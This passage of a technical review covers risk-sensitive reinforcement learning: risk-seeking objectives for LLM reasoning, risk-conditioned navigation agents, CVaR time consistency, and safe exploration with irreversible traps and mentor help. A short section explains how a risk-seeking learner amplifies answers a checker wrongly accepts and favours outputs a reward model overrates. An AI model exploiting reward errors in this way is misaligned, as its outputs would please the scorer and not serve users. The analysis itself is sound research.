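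Compared with a constant b of 1.5, the falling b raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points and pass@64 by 0.8 to 2.2 points on three competition benchmarks. The gains are small, and Yu and colleagues used the evaluation results to choose both the schedules and the model versions they report. Their repeated tests measure variation between samples from one trained model, not between training runs.

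They also suggest starting b at −log(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the model's average solve rate before training. A rate of 66% gives 1.08, and a rate of 90% would give 2.30. Recalculating this value during training would raise b as the model improved, the reverse of the schedules that Jiang and colleagues tried.

*DocPO* (2026) increases its preference for top answers over time by raising each reward to a power that grows during training. At a power of 1, a reward of 0.9 counts 1.13 times as much as a reward of 0.8, and at a power of 4 it counts 1.6 times as much. The aim is to learn from a broad range of answers first and to separate nearly correct ones later. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) instead makes sampling more random early in each response and less random later, which changes the behaviour policy but not the objective.

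### Noise and reward errors

Risk-seeking updates depend more on rare events, which makes them noisier. For the problem with a 1% solve rate, 85% of groups contain no success and give no update. Setting b = 2 more than doubles the update from a group with one success. Yu and colleagues also point out that estimating E[exp(b·r)] from a small group may give a biased gradient.

The same amplification applies to wrong answers that the checker accepts. Suppose it accepts 1% of wrong answers. About one accepted answer in 900 is then wrong on a problem that the model solves 90% of the time, but about half are wrong on a problem that it solves 1% of the time. If the only accepted answer in a group of 16 is wrong, training at b = 2 reinforces it 2.3 times as strongly as risk-neutral training would. The objective does reduce the harm when the checker rejects a correct answer on an easy problem, where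 the penalty is 0.43 instead of 0.94.

This argument follows from the formula, but the size of the effect in practice depends on how accurate the checker is. Final answers in mathematics are relatively easy to check. A learned reward model that scores essays or advice would probably make more errors, and a risk-seeking learner would favour the responses that the reward model overrates most.

### Whether higher pass@k means new abilities

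*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that every line of reasoning in a model trained with reinforcement learning was already present in its base model. According to the review in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), the base model's pass@k eventually overtakes the trained model's as k increases.

Jiang and colleagues offer some evidence against this limit. They tested five models with up to 1,024 attempts. With b = 8, three of the models beat their untrained versions even at high k, where GRPO fell below the untrained versions. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct did not.

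Even the successful cases don't establish that the models learned new reasoning. If a model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts, its pass@1024 is about 40%. Raising its success rate to one in 200 lifts that to over 99%, although the model could already produce the solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) says the boundary has moved if previously unsolved problems become solvable with the same number of attempts. It also notes that standard training has nothing to reinforce when no sampled response is correct, as happens on the problems that most need new reasoning.

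Guessing also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Two of the benchmarks come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right answer in 1,024 attempts, but only a 3% chance in 32. Jiang and colleagues found that risk-seeking training produced more distinct final answers and took this as a sign of more diverse reasoning, but a problem with one correct answer can have many wrong ones. Yu and colleagues also removed the final answers and found more variation in the remaining text. They caution that this variation could reflect wording or length as well as different ways of solving the problem.

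## Changing the risk level after training

An operator may want a robot to move more carefully in a crowded corridor than in an empty one, without retraining it for each one. IQN makes it easy to change the risk level α after training. But a similar agent did badly in the Guarded Maze when it became cautious only after training, because its predictions were still based on making risk-neutral choices later on. Training therefore has to prepare an agent for a change in α.

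### One policy for many levels

Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, train a single agent for all risk levels at once. Their method gives α as an extra input to both the actor and the critic. The actor chooses a wheeled robot's speed and turning rate, and the critic predicts the return distribution. IQN can average the quantiles for each action on a short list, but it can't do this for every possible speed because speed can take any value. An actor therefore has to learn the best choice for each risk level.

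At the start of each training episode, the algorithm draws α uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and keeps it until the episode ends. When the critic learns from a step, its target uses the next action the robot would choose at the same α. The estimates for α = 0.25 therefore describe a robot that stays at 0.25, which removes the mismatch in the maze as long as α doesn't change during an episode.

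Choi and colleagues compared two ways of using the data. The "stored" version trains on each step only at the α the robot was using when it took that step. The "resampling" version draws a new α every time it reuses a step, so experience from less cautious episodes also improves the estimates for cautious levels.

The agents were tested over 500 episodes in 50 simulated environments that the robot had not seen before. In the narrow setting, the robot saw only what lay ahead. In the sparse setting, it saw in all directions but received only one reading in ten. The table gives averages per episode for the resampling version and for an ordinary risk-neutral agent.

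| Agent | Collisions, narrow | Reward, narrow | Collisions, sparse | Reward, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
| α = 0.75 | 0.81 | 452 | 0.42 | 508 |
| α = 1 | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| Ordinary risk-neutral agent | 1.76 | 477 | 1.62 | 492 |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.25 cut collisions by 42% and reward by 12% in the narrow setting, and collisions by 65% and reward by 3% in the sparse one. Over the settings that all methods shared, the resampling version averaged 0.64 and 0.26 collisions, the stored version 0.95 and 0.44, and agents trained separately for one risk level 0.91 and 0.68. One likely reason is that a separately trained cautious agent never collects the bold episodes that the resampling version learns from.

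Choi and colleagues also trained an agent with a risk measure that gives less weight to better returns but never discards them. In the narrow setting, this agent earned 507 to 515 points, more than the CVaR agent earned at any risk level, with 0.48 to 0.68 collisions. Ignoring the upper part of the distribution may have reduced the CVaR agent's reward without making it safer.

On a real robot in an office, the ordinary agent collided five times in two runs of 54 metres. The risk-conditioned agent had no collisions at α = 0.25 and one at α = 0.75. Two runs per setting are too few to show whether the collision rate differs between the two risk levels, but the robot switched between them without retraining.

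### Reading the level from the lower tail

Someone still has to choose α for each trip. *Adaptive Risk-Tendency* (Liu, van Kampen and de Croon, 2022) introduces ART, which lets a small drone change α in flight. The survey *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) notes that drones of this size lack sensors such as lidar, so they see little of their surroundings. Liu and colleagues' drone has four laser range finders, pointing forward, back, left and right, and can't detect an obstacle between the beams.

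ART's signal is the spread of the lower half of the return distribution for the action the drone has just chosen:

RTV = average of (quantile − median)² over the lower half of the quantiles

The risky action returns −10 with probability 0.1 and 10 otherwise. Its median return is 10, and a fifth of the lower half of its return distribution is at −10, so its RTV is 0.2 × 20² = 80. The safe action's RTV is 0.

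The rule keeps two numbers, w₁ and w₂. Whenever RTV changes by f, it subtracts ηf from w₁ and adds ηf to w₂. The risk level is

α = 0.1 + 0.9 · exp(w₁)/(exp(w₁) + exp(w₂))

so it falls towards 0.1 as RTV rises. Liu and colleagues describe this as forecasting uncertainty. But the successive changes in RTV add up to the difference between its current value and its first one, so the rule has no memory of anything in between. With their step size of η = 0.5 and a starting α of 0.98, a rise of 4 in RTV gives α = 0.55 and a rise of 8 gives 0.12. If RTV returns to its first value, α returns to 0.98.

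These numbers depend on the units of reward, since doubling every reward quadruples RTV. RTV also measures spread, so it can be low for a dangerous action. An action that returns −10 with probability 0.9 and 10 otherwise has a median of −10 and an RTV of 0. If every available action were almost certain to end in a crash, the rule would push α up.

In one recorded flight, the drone started at α = 1, which is risk-neutral, and flew at full speed for two seconds. RTV then rose among the obstacles and α fell. After about eight seconds, the drone reached clearer space and became risk-neutral again. Liu and colleagues start at 1 because the drone doesn't yet know the environment, whereas ARA treats unfamiliarity as a reason for caution.

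They compared ART with fixed risk levels in 100 simulated environments for each number of obstacles. With two obstacles, all the agents did about equally well. The table gives the success rate, collision rate and average flight time for the harder environments.

| Risk level | 6 obstacles | Time | 12 obstacles | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 74 / 15 | 12.5 s | 59 / 17 | 18.5 s |
| 0.25 | 72 / 17 | 10.2 s | 67 / 25 | 13.2 s |
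| 0.5 | 73 / 19 | 8.5 s | 66 / 28 | 9.5 s |
| 1 | 67 / 30 | 7.9 s | 57 / 41 | 8.1 s |
| ART | 77 / 17 | 8.3 s | 70 / 15 | 11.8 s |

ART collided about as rarely as the most cautious agent and arrived much sooner. Its success rate was only 3 points higher than that of the best fixed risk level, a difference too small to mean much with 100 environments. Liu and colleagues also report an advantage in real flights. But in the later comparison by Wu and colleagues, ART collided as often as a risk-neutral agent when there were 12 obstacles.

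### Distance to the nearest obstacle

*Robust Unmanned Surface Vehicle Navigation with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, McConnell and Englot, 2023) uses a simpler signal for a simulated boat that has to reach a goal through obstacles and currents. It sets α to the distance to the nearest obstacle divided by 10 metres, the range of the boat's lidar, or to 1 if nothing is in range. When the nearest obstacle is 2.5 metres away, the boat acts at α = 0.25.

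This rule doesn't depend on the units of reward, and an operator can easily predict what it will do. But the boat can't detect currents in advance, so a whirlpool in open water leaves α at 1. Lin and colleagues also trained the boat entirely at α = 1, so it doesn't act cautiously until it is deployed and close to an obstacle.

They report that the rule improved the success rate. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) later tested it on the same task and found almost no difference from a neutral agent, with 74.0% against 73.3% success in the hardest setting. In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, they argue that both ART and the distance rule rely on signals that can miss hidden dangers.

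### A set of weightings in place of one level

Zhang and colleagues score each of their boat's possible actions by a weighted average of 64 quantiles of its return, rather than trying to find the right α for each moment. They use the least favourable weights whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weighting is at most ρ. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. At ρ = 0 the boat is risk-neutral, and a larger ρ lets the weights concentrate on bad returns.

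The worst weights are proportional to exp(−λ · quantile), as in the entropic measure, but the algorithm finds λ separately for each action so that the weights lie at exactly the permitted distance. Multiplying all rewards by ten divides λ by ten and leaves the weights unchanged, so ρ doesn't have the entropic measure's problem with units.

For small ρ, the value is roughly the average return minus √(2ρ) standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues used ρ = 0.005 for the boat, which subtracts about a tenth of a standard deviation. This raises the weight on the risky action's loss from 10% to 13% and lowers the action's value from 8 to 7.4, the same as CVaR at α = 0.76. In a drone task they used ρ = 0.0001, which corresponds to α = 0.96 in this example. The method is barely cautious at these settings, and it still depends on ρ, which they chose on separate test layouts and then kept fixed.

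They also changed the training so that the agent draws random quantile weights for each decision, and these weights become more equal as training continues. The table shows the boat's success rate, in per cent, for each way of choosing actions after training. The hard setting had 8 whirlpools and 10 obstacles, and the easy setting had 4 whirlpools and 6 obstacles.

| Rule after training | Neutral training, easy | Neutral training, hard | Random weights in training, easy | Random weights in training, hard |
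|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.25 | 31 | 17 | 9 | 9 |
| α = 0.5 | 55 | 43 | 95 | 83 |
| α = 0.75 | 92 | 67 | 97 | 81 |
| α = 1 | 93 | 73 | 96 | 83 |
| Distance rule | 93 | 74 | 97 | 80 |
| ART's rule | 89 | 65 | 96 | 72 |
| Worst-case weights | – | – | 97 | 87 |

The new training helped more than the new rule. The gap between 87% and 83% in the last column is about one standard error, with 150 layouts per setting. In the drone task, the success rate was 84.3% with the worst-case weights and 84.0% with the best fixed level, compared with 70.2% for the best fixed level after the older training.

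The reason the training helped is less clear. Zhang and colleagues credit exploration under varied preferences, but their agent also takes purely random actions, almost always at first. If training lasts 3 million steps, as it did for Lin and colleagues, only about 40 of the first 5,000 actions use the random weights. By step 50,000, the weights are nine-tenths equal. The weights also select the next action in the training target, which may matter more. All the tests were in simulation, and the three sets of layouts show how results vary between layouts but not between training runs.

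### Levels the agent was not trained for

At α = 0.25 the boat failed in most runs after either kind of training. In the hard setting, the version with random weights hit something or left the area in 91% of runs, compared with 18% when it acted risk-neutrally. Even in the easy setting, its few successful trips took 146 seconds on average instead of 34. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to α = 0.25 discarding three-quarters of the distribution. That can't be the whole reason, because Choi and colleagues' robot had few collisions at the same level.

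Choi and colleagues had trained for that level, but the boat was trained with neutral or nearly neutral risk preferences, so it had the same mismatch as the agent in the maze. This mismatch can mislead a cautious agent. Suppose a door leads to a choice between a sure reward of 2 and an even gamble on 0 or 6, while staying outside gives a reward of 1. A neutral agent takes the gamble, so its network predicts that the door leads to 0 or 6. If the operator then lowers α to 0.5, the agent values the door at 0 and stays outside, even though it would have taken the sure 2 if it had gone in.

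The boat may also have reached situations that its training hardly covered. A neutral boat heads for the goal, so it gathers little experience of drifting slowly among whirlpools, and its network has to extrapolate the returns there. Likewise, an agent that trained cautiously and avoided narrow passages has little or no data from them, so raising α makes it rely on extrapolation just when it starts to take more risk.

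Training over a range of risk levels reduces both problems but doesn't remove them for a rule that changes α from moment to moment, because each of Choi and colleagues' estimates assumes that the level stays constant until the episode ends. ART has a further mismatch because Liu and colleagues drew a random α for each training episode but didn't give it to the network as an input, so the network has to use the same estimates for every level.

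### When a constant level reverses a plan

An agent may abandon its plan even if its estimates are exact and α stays fixed. Suppose an agent uses α = 0.5 and starts with a fair coin toss. Heads gives a reward of 10. Tails leads to the same choice as behind the door, between a sure 2 and a gamble with equal chances of 0 and 6.

Before the toss, the worst half of all runs are the tails runs. These average 2 if the agent plans to take the sure 2, and 3 if it plans to gamble, because half then yield 0 and half yield 6. The agent therefore plans to gamble. Once the coin has landed on tails, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes is the 0, so the agent prefers the sure 2.

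| Plan after tails | CVaR before the toss | CVaR after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gamble on 0 or 6 | 3 | 0 |

The agent's plan already allowed for everything the agent has learned. The reversal happens at any α between 0.375 and 0.75. Below that range the agent prefers the sure 2 from the beginning, and above it the agent still prefers the gamble after tails.

To keep the original plan, the agent has to change its level. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give the general rule, which goes back to work by Pflug and Pichler. After an event with probability p, the level becomes

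α · ζ/p

where ζ is the share of the worst runs that pass through that event. Tails has p = 0.5, and all of the worst runs pass through it, so ζ = 1 and the level rises to 0.5 × 1/0.5 = 1. The agent should judge the gamble by its average, which is 3. Heads has ζ = 0, so nothing that happens after it affects the CVaR. An agent that starts at α = 0.25 would move to 0.5 after tails and take the sure 2, as it had planned.

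To maximize CVaR at a fixed α, an agent therefore has to change its risk level during the episode. An agent that applies α = 0.5 afresh in every state, as IQN does, takes the sure 2 and gets a CVaR of 2 instead of 3. A dynamic risk measure avoids the reversal because its initial evaluation already assumes the later choice, but the agent still takes the sure 2. Delage points out that a dynamic measure can also be harder to interpret than a static one.

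Users don't always want time consistency, which rules out such reversals. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026) argue in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning* that the starting time deserves special treatment in financial planning, because that is when people set their budgets. An operator who judges a fleet of robots by the worst half of its complete runs is in a similar position and should want the gamble. Someone who cares only about what happens from now on may reasonably want the sure 2.

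### A flaw in planning with a moving level

In 2015, Chow, Tamar and colleagues proposed finding the best policy by adding the current risk level to the state. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task and computes the best value for every combination of state and risk level. The agent starts at level α and moves to a new level after each step. Other researchers adopted the method, for example to plan the motion of automated vehicles, and thought it would find the best policy if the grid of levels was fine enough.

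Hau and colleagues show that the algorithm can fail however fine the grid is. In their counterexample, α is 0.5 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, it can take a reward of 0 or a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The second state always gives 10. The worst half of the agent's runs averages 0 if it takes the 0 and −14 if it gambles, so the best possible CVaR is 0, but the algorithm computes 4.

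The formula correctly evaluates a given policy by finding the ζ that makes its value lowest. The error arises when the algorithm searches for the best policy. It should fix a policy before finding the worst ζ, but it lets the agent choose a different action for each ζ. When ζ for the first state is 1, the level there is 1 and the gamble is worth its average of 40. When ζ is small, the level is low and the agent takes 0. The lowest value comes at ζ = 0.6, where both actions are worth 0 and the second state contributes 0.4 × 10 = 4. No real policy can achieve this value, because the agent has to act without knowing which ζ will be the worst for it. The two actions also tie at this level, so the agent could pick the gamble and get −14.

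The formula is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy. An older approach, which keeps track of the reward collected so far, also still works. In the coin example, the agent can keep the threshold y = 6 from the CVaR formula and try to fall short of it by as little as possible on average. After tails, the sure 2 falls short by 4 and the gamble by an average of 3, so the agent gambles as planned. But tracking the running total makes the planning problem much larger, because the total can take any value.

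ART and the distance rule change α for a different purpose, to respond to local danger. Their adjustments don't depend on which runs fall in the worst fraction overall, so a low collision rate under these rules doesn't show that the agent has the best CVaR at any level.

### When the agent keeps learning

The robots, drones and boats in these studies stopped learning before their tests, so a change in α affected only their actions. If an agent keeps learning while it is in use, lowering α for safety also changes the data it learns from.

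Liu and colleagues' training memory holds 50,000 steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 83 minutes of flight. If their drone kept learning in flight with the same memory, the memory would contain only cautious flight 83 minutes after the operator lowered α. The drone would get no new results from the faster routes it now avoids, and its old estimates for them would no longer match its current skill. If the operator later raised α again, the drone would use those outdated estimates to choose among the routes.

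Caution that prevents crashes could also remove the evidence that justified it, because the network may gradually predict fewer crashes as past ones drop out of memory. In the earlier example, suppose the estimated probability of the risky action's loss drifts from 10% to 2%. At α = 0.25 the action then seems to be worth 8.4 instead of 2, so the agent chooses it over the safe 5, even though its setting is still cautious. The effect would be stronger with ART's rule, because the drop in RTV from 80 to 16 would also raise α.

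Keeping some old crashes in memory would slow this drift. Choi and colleagues' resampling would also help, since it can train the cautious risk levels on experience gathered at bolder ones, for as long as the agent stores that experience. To collect more, the operator would have to run some episodes at a higher α, and outside a simulator those episodes carry the danger that led the operator to lower α.

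## Exploration and irreversible harm in open-ended environments

An operator who runs some episodes at a higher α to refresh an agent's data can stop once the agent knows the task well. In an open-ended environment, the agent may never reach that point because new situations keep arising. Some of these may be traps, states from which the agent can't recover, so it can't learn about them by trial and error.

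### What counts as open-ended

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the viewpoint of an observer who watches a system produce a sequence of things, called artifacts, and tries to predict the next ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended if it is both novel and learnable:

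- Novel: for every t and every T > t, some later artifact T′ has a larger expected error, E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnable: for every t < t′ < T, the longer history gives a smaller expected error, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

In an open-ended system, an observer who stops learning meets bigger and bigger surprises (novelty), while one who keeps learning predicts better (learnability). A television showing random static is learnable but not novel, because the observer soon learns the odds and the only uncertainty left is chance. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated kinds of static, it is novel but not learnable, because earlier channels don't help predict the next one. Exploration bonuses usually rely on epistemic uncertainty shrinking, but in an open-ended system it never runs out.

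Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before its progress levelled off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended over that time horizon.

Games serve as smaller test environments. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game that generates a new map for each episode and scores the agent on 22 achievements. NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game, and a character who dies stays dead. Minecraft generates a practically unlimited world in which players set their own goals. Crafter's list of achievements is fixed, so an observer who cares only about those must eventually see nothing new. Death in Crafter or NetHack is also a mild trap, because a researcher can start another game and let the agent keep what it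 has learned.

The definition assumes that the observer doesn't intervene in the system, but an exploring agent does, and its risk level affects which situations it sees. A very cautious agent could make an open-ended world look like a fixed task by never leaving the part it knows.

### Entering a new region

Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a return of 0 or enter a new region. The region contains a discovery worth 200 with probability 0.20, a trap with a return of −2,000 with probability 0.01, and nothing otherwise. The average return from entering is 0.20 × 200 − 0.01 × 2,000 = 20, so a risk-neutral agent enters.

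For a CVaR agent with α of at least 0.8, the worst fraction α of outcomes contains the trap, all the empty regions and some of the discoveries. Entering is then worth (200 × (α − 0.8) − 20)/α, which is positive only if α is above 0.9.

| Risk level α | Value of entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | enter |
| 0.95 | 10.5 | enter |
| 0.9 | 0 | tie |
| 0.8 | −25 | stay |
| 0.5 | −40 | stay |
| 0.1 | −200 | stay |

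The trap explains only part of this reluctance. Even without traps, an agent with α of 0.8 or less would see no gain in CVaR from exploring, because the worst 80% of regions would all be empty. CVaR gives less weight to rare discoveries as well as more weight to rare disasters, so even slight risk aversion can stop an agent from exploring when most searches fail.

The risk-neutral agent has the opposite problem. If it sets out to enter 100 such regions, it has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of meeting a trap. An agent that keeps going until a trap stops it makes 20 discoveries on average, worth 4,000 in total, and loses half that amount when it meets the trap.

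The answer also changes if the agent judges all the regions together instead of one at a time. A plan to enter 100 regions, stopping at the first trap, has an average total of about 1,270. An agent using static CVaR accepts this plan at any α above about 0.7, because discoveries in some regions make up for finding nothing in others. An agent with α = 0.8 would therefore accept the whole plan but refuse to enter any region if it judged each one separately.

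### Rules built for fixed tasks

A risk schedule needs a known end point. Greenberg and colleagues' formula divides by the total number of training steps, but an open-ended environment has no such total. With the values from their maze, α drops below 0.9 after 21 of 250 steps, and the agent would refuse every new region after that. Wu and colleagues' cautious-first schedule peaks at 0.9, so an agent following it would never have a positive reason to enter a new region. A designer could restart a bold-first schedule for each new region, but the agent would then face the 1% chance of a trap in each one.

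ARA, which makes the agent more cautious by lowering α in unfamiliar states, needs no end date. It measures the unfamiliarity of the agent's current state, so the agent might cross a familiar border with little caution and become cautious only once inside the new region, too late to avoid the trap. If ARA measured the region ahead instead, the agent would be most cautious where discoveries lie. The formula gives α = 0.9 when unfamiliarity is about a tenth of the average, and a new region would normally be far above that, so α would be lower there.

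Count-based optimism has the opposite weakness. A new region has a count of zero and gets the full exploration bonus, so the agent keeps entering new regions unless it can apply what it learned in earlier ones.

The agent also cannot safely measure the danger first. If 1% of regions contain traps, it has a 61% chance of getting through 50 regions without encountering one. Its estimated return distribution would then include no traps, so CVaR would not reflect the risk. To be 95% confident from its own trials that fewer than 1% of regions contain traps, the agent would need about 300 safe entries in a row. If the true rate is 1%, it has only a 5% chance of surviving that many.

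### Why trying everything ends badly

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which until it has taken one, so no level of risk aversion can help it choose.

Many guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that someone resets it after each episode. Others require only that the agent do well from wherever it ends up. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that even this weaker aim is dangerous. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected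 future reward approaches the best still attainable from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap can meet this standard by getting the most reward still available there.

"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" proves that, with probability 1, any event either happens to an asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer gets recurring opportunities to cause its destruction. The paper proves a slightly weaker version for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

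The first step of the proof is to show that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has tried some course of action ten times and then stops. A computer could simulate an environment that matches the real one so far but gives maximum reward forever after the eleventh try. The agent has to be optimal there too, so it must eventually try an eleventh time, and the same argument applies to the twelfth.

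If each try has at least a fixed chance ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. With ε = 0.01, this limit is about 37% after 100 tries and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

The theorem assumes that near-maximal reward never lasts forever in the real environment, because an agent that found such lasting reward could safely stop exploring. It also does not specify when the disaster will happen. Its main practical limit is that it requires the agent to be optimal in every computable environment, including ones a designer would never take seriously. An agent that assigns those environments a low enough probability can stop exploring.

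Cohen and colleagues give an example of a Bayesian agent that does stop exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a probability of one half that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 per step, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the action still gives 0 at step 100, the agent puts the chance that it will ever give 1 at 1 in 103. Another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries it again.

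This risk-neutral agent stops exploring once it expects to lose more from further tries than it would gain, even though it may have a small chance of missing a permanently better action. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when exploration is dangerous.

### Asking for help

An agent can avoid some of these trials if it can ask someone who already knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that explores only by deferring to a mentor, who chooses its actions, and it defers more often when it expects to learn more. Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. But it has to weigh every computable environment, so the design is idealised.

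In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that mainly needs to recognise when a situation is unlike those it has asked about. At each step, the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks what a mentor would do. An action a has a probability μ(x, a) of avoiding catastrophe, which the agent never observes. The product of these probabilities over T steps is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Its regret is the mentor's chance minus its own.

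Their key assumption, local generalization, is that advice for one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in x, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

where L is a constant. A doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for instance, probably applies to a 3.1 mm spot.

Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks a mentor for help falls to zero, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. The wrong action is only slightly dangerous each time, but the agent faces the choice repeatedly.

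With a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, no single mistake has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them. Its chance of surviving the million steps is about 1 in 77,000. An agent that ignored each risk because it was small would miss the cumulative danger.

The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It learns to predict the mentor's actions by asking occasional questions at random. Before acting on a prediction, it checks whether the mentor chose the same action when asked about a similar situation, and asks again if not. Learning limits the number of mistakes, and the check limits how dangerous each one can be. If a situation is described by n dimensions, the regret falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)),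 so the agent's total added risk of catastrophe approaches zero.

Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent gets a single run without resets, and its regret is the reward the mentor would have collected from the same starting point minus its own. Entering Hell therefore keeps counting against the agent, unlike under asymptotic optimality. The average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both fall roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table gives this factor as a percentage, ignoring constants and logarithms.

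| Dimensions n | After a million steps | After a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 32% | 18% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |

With ten dimensions, the bound falls to 10% only after 10²² steps. These are upper limits, so an agent may need much less help in practice, but they guarantee little independence in high-dimensional environments.

Open-endedness could further weaken the guarantee of fewer questions. The limit on questions also grows with the nth power of the distance between the two most different situations the agent meets, so the guarantee holds only if that distance grows more slowly than T^(1/(n(n+1))). Over a million steps, that allows about a tenfold increase for n = 2 but only about a 13% increase for n = 10.

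The agent in this theory responds to the same signal as ARA, but by asking a question instead of becoming more cautious. In the region example, a mentor who could recognise traps would raise the average return from 20 to 40, so asking would be worthwhile if it reduced the return by less than 20 per region. However, the guarantee only covers performance close to the mentor's. If the mentor never enters new regions, the agent can satisfy the guarantee by staying at home. Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can eventually do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, but this result assumes a finite number of states.

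The mentor may also be no better informed than the agent. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid some dangerous sequences of actions without recognising the danger, simply because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. A mentor asked about such a sequence might approve it. This is more likely in an environment that keeps producing situations nobody has seen.

### Confining caution to what can't be undone

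Caution would reduce exploration less if the agent applied it only to actions it couldn't reverse. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train simulated robots on tasks with irreversible states, such as when the robot has pushed an object off the table. Their algorithm learns to detect and avoid these states, and asks for help if the robot enters one anyway. They report that it needs less data and fewer human interventions than existing methods. The robot can recover with help, so these states aren't strictly traps.

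An agent can also use the order of its experiences to look for irreversible changes. Plaut and colleagues (2024) describe a method by Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) that uses this idea. If one state always comes before another, the agent infers that it can't get back from the second to the first. For example, a vase is always whole before it is broken.

The same rule could mislead an agent that explores new regions. The agent always leaves home before it reaches a region for the first time, so every first visit looks irreversible until the agent has gone back. A short trip followed by an immediate return would show that the agent can get back, but only if its first step into the region can be undone. The rule also doesn't measure harm, since many irreversible changes are harmless or useful.

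Even an imperfect detector could help a great deal. Suppose a detector flags 90% of traps and wrongly flags 10% of other regions. If the agent enters only unflagged regions, its average return per region on offer rises from 20 to 34, and its chance of meeting a trap in 100 regions falls from 63% to about 10%. If the detector catches only half of the traps, the average return is 26 and the chance of meeting a trap is 39%.

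The agent gets this benefit only if it is willing to explore the regions that the detector passes. At α = 0.8 it would still avoid them, because most are empty. It therefore needs two values of α, one close to risk-neutral for actions it believes it can undo and a strongly risk-averse one for the rest. An error in the detector then matters more than a small error in either α.

Some irreversible harm builds up gradually. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, simulates workers whose knees wear out at a rate they can't safely discover. Each worker receives a pain signal that depends on its current work, and it remembers which activities hurt. The same work hurts more as the knee wears, so a fixed limit on pain becomes stricter over the worker's life without a schedule for tightening it.

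In 2,000 simulated bodies, this raised the average age at the end of working life from 55.2 to 59.6 and career output from 33.7 to 36.1. Most of the gain came from memory, since an agent that felt pain but forgot it the next day gained only about one year. Without memory, optimism about untried options causes the harm, because the agent leaves work that hurts for the best-paid work whose pain it hasn't yet felt, then returns when the pain fades.

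The comparison agents didn't know which work was gentle. For an agent trained on a population of bodies, the same pain signal added only 0.65 years and reduced output by 0.54, because its training had already taught it when to take care. A fixed schedule may work well when there are many similar earlier lives to learn from, but an agent facing new kinds of damage wouldn't have that advantage. Maass's agents had a fixed set of activities, so the study doesn't test an open-ended environment.

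### Agents that stop looking

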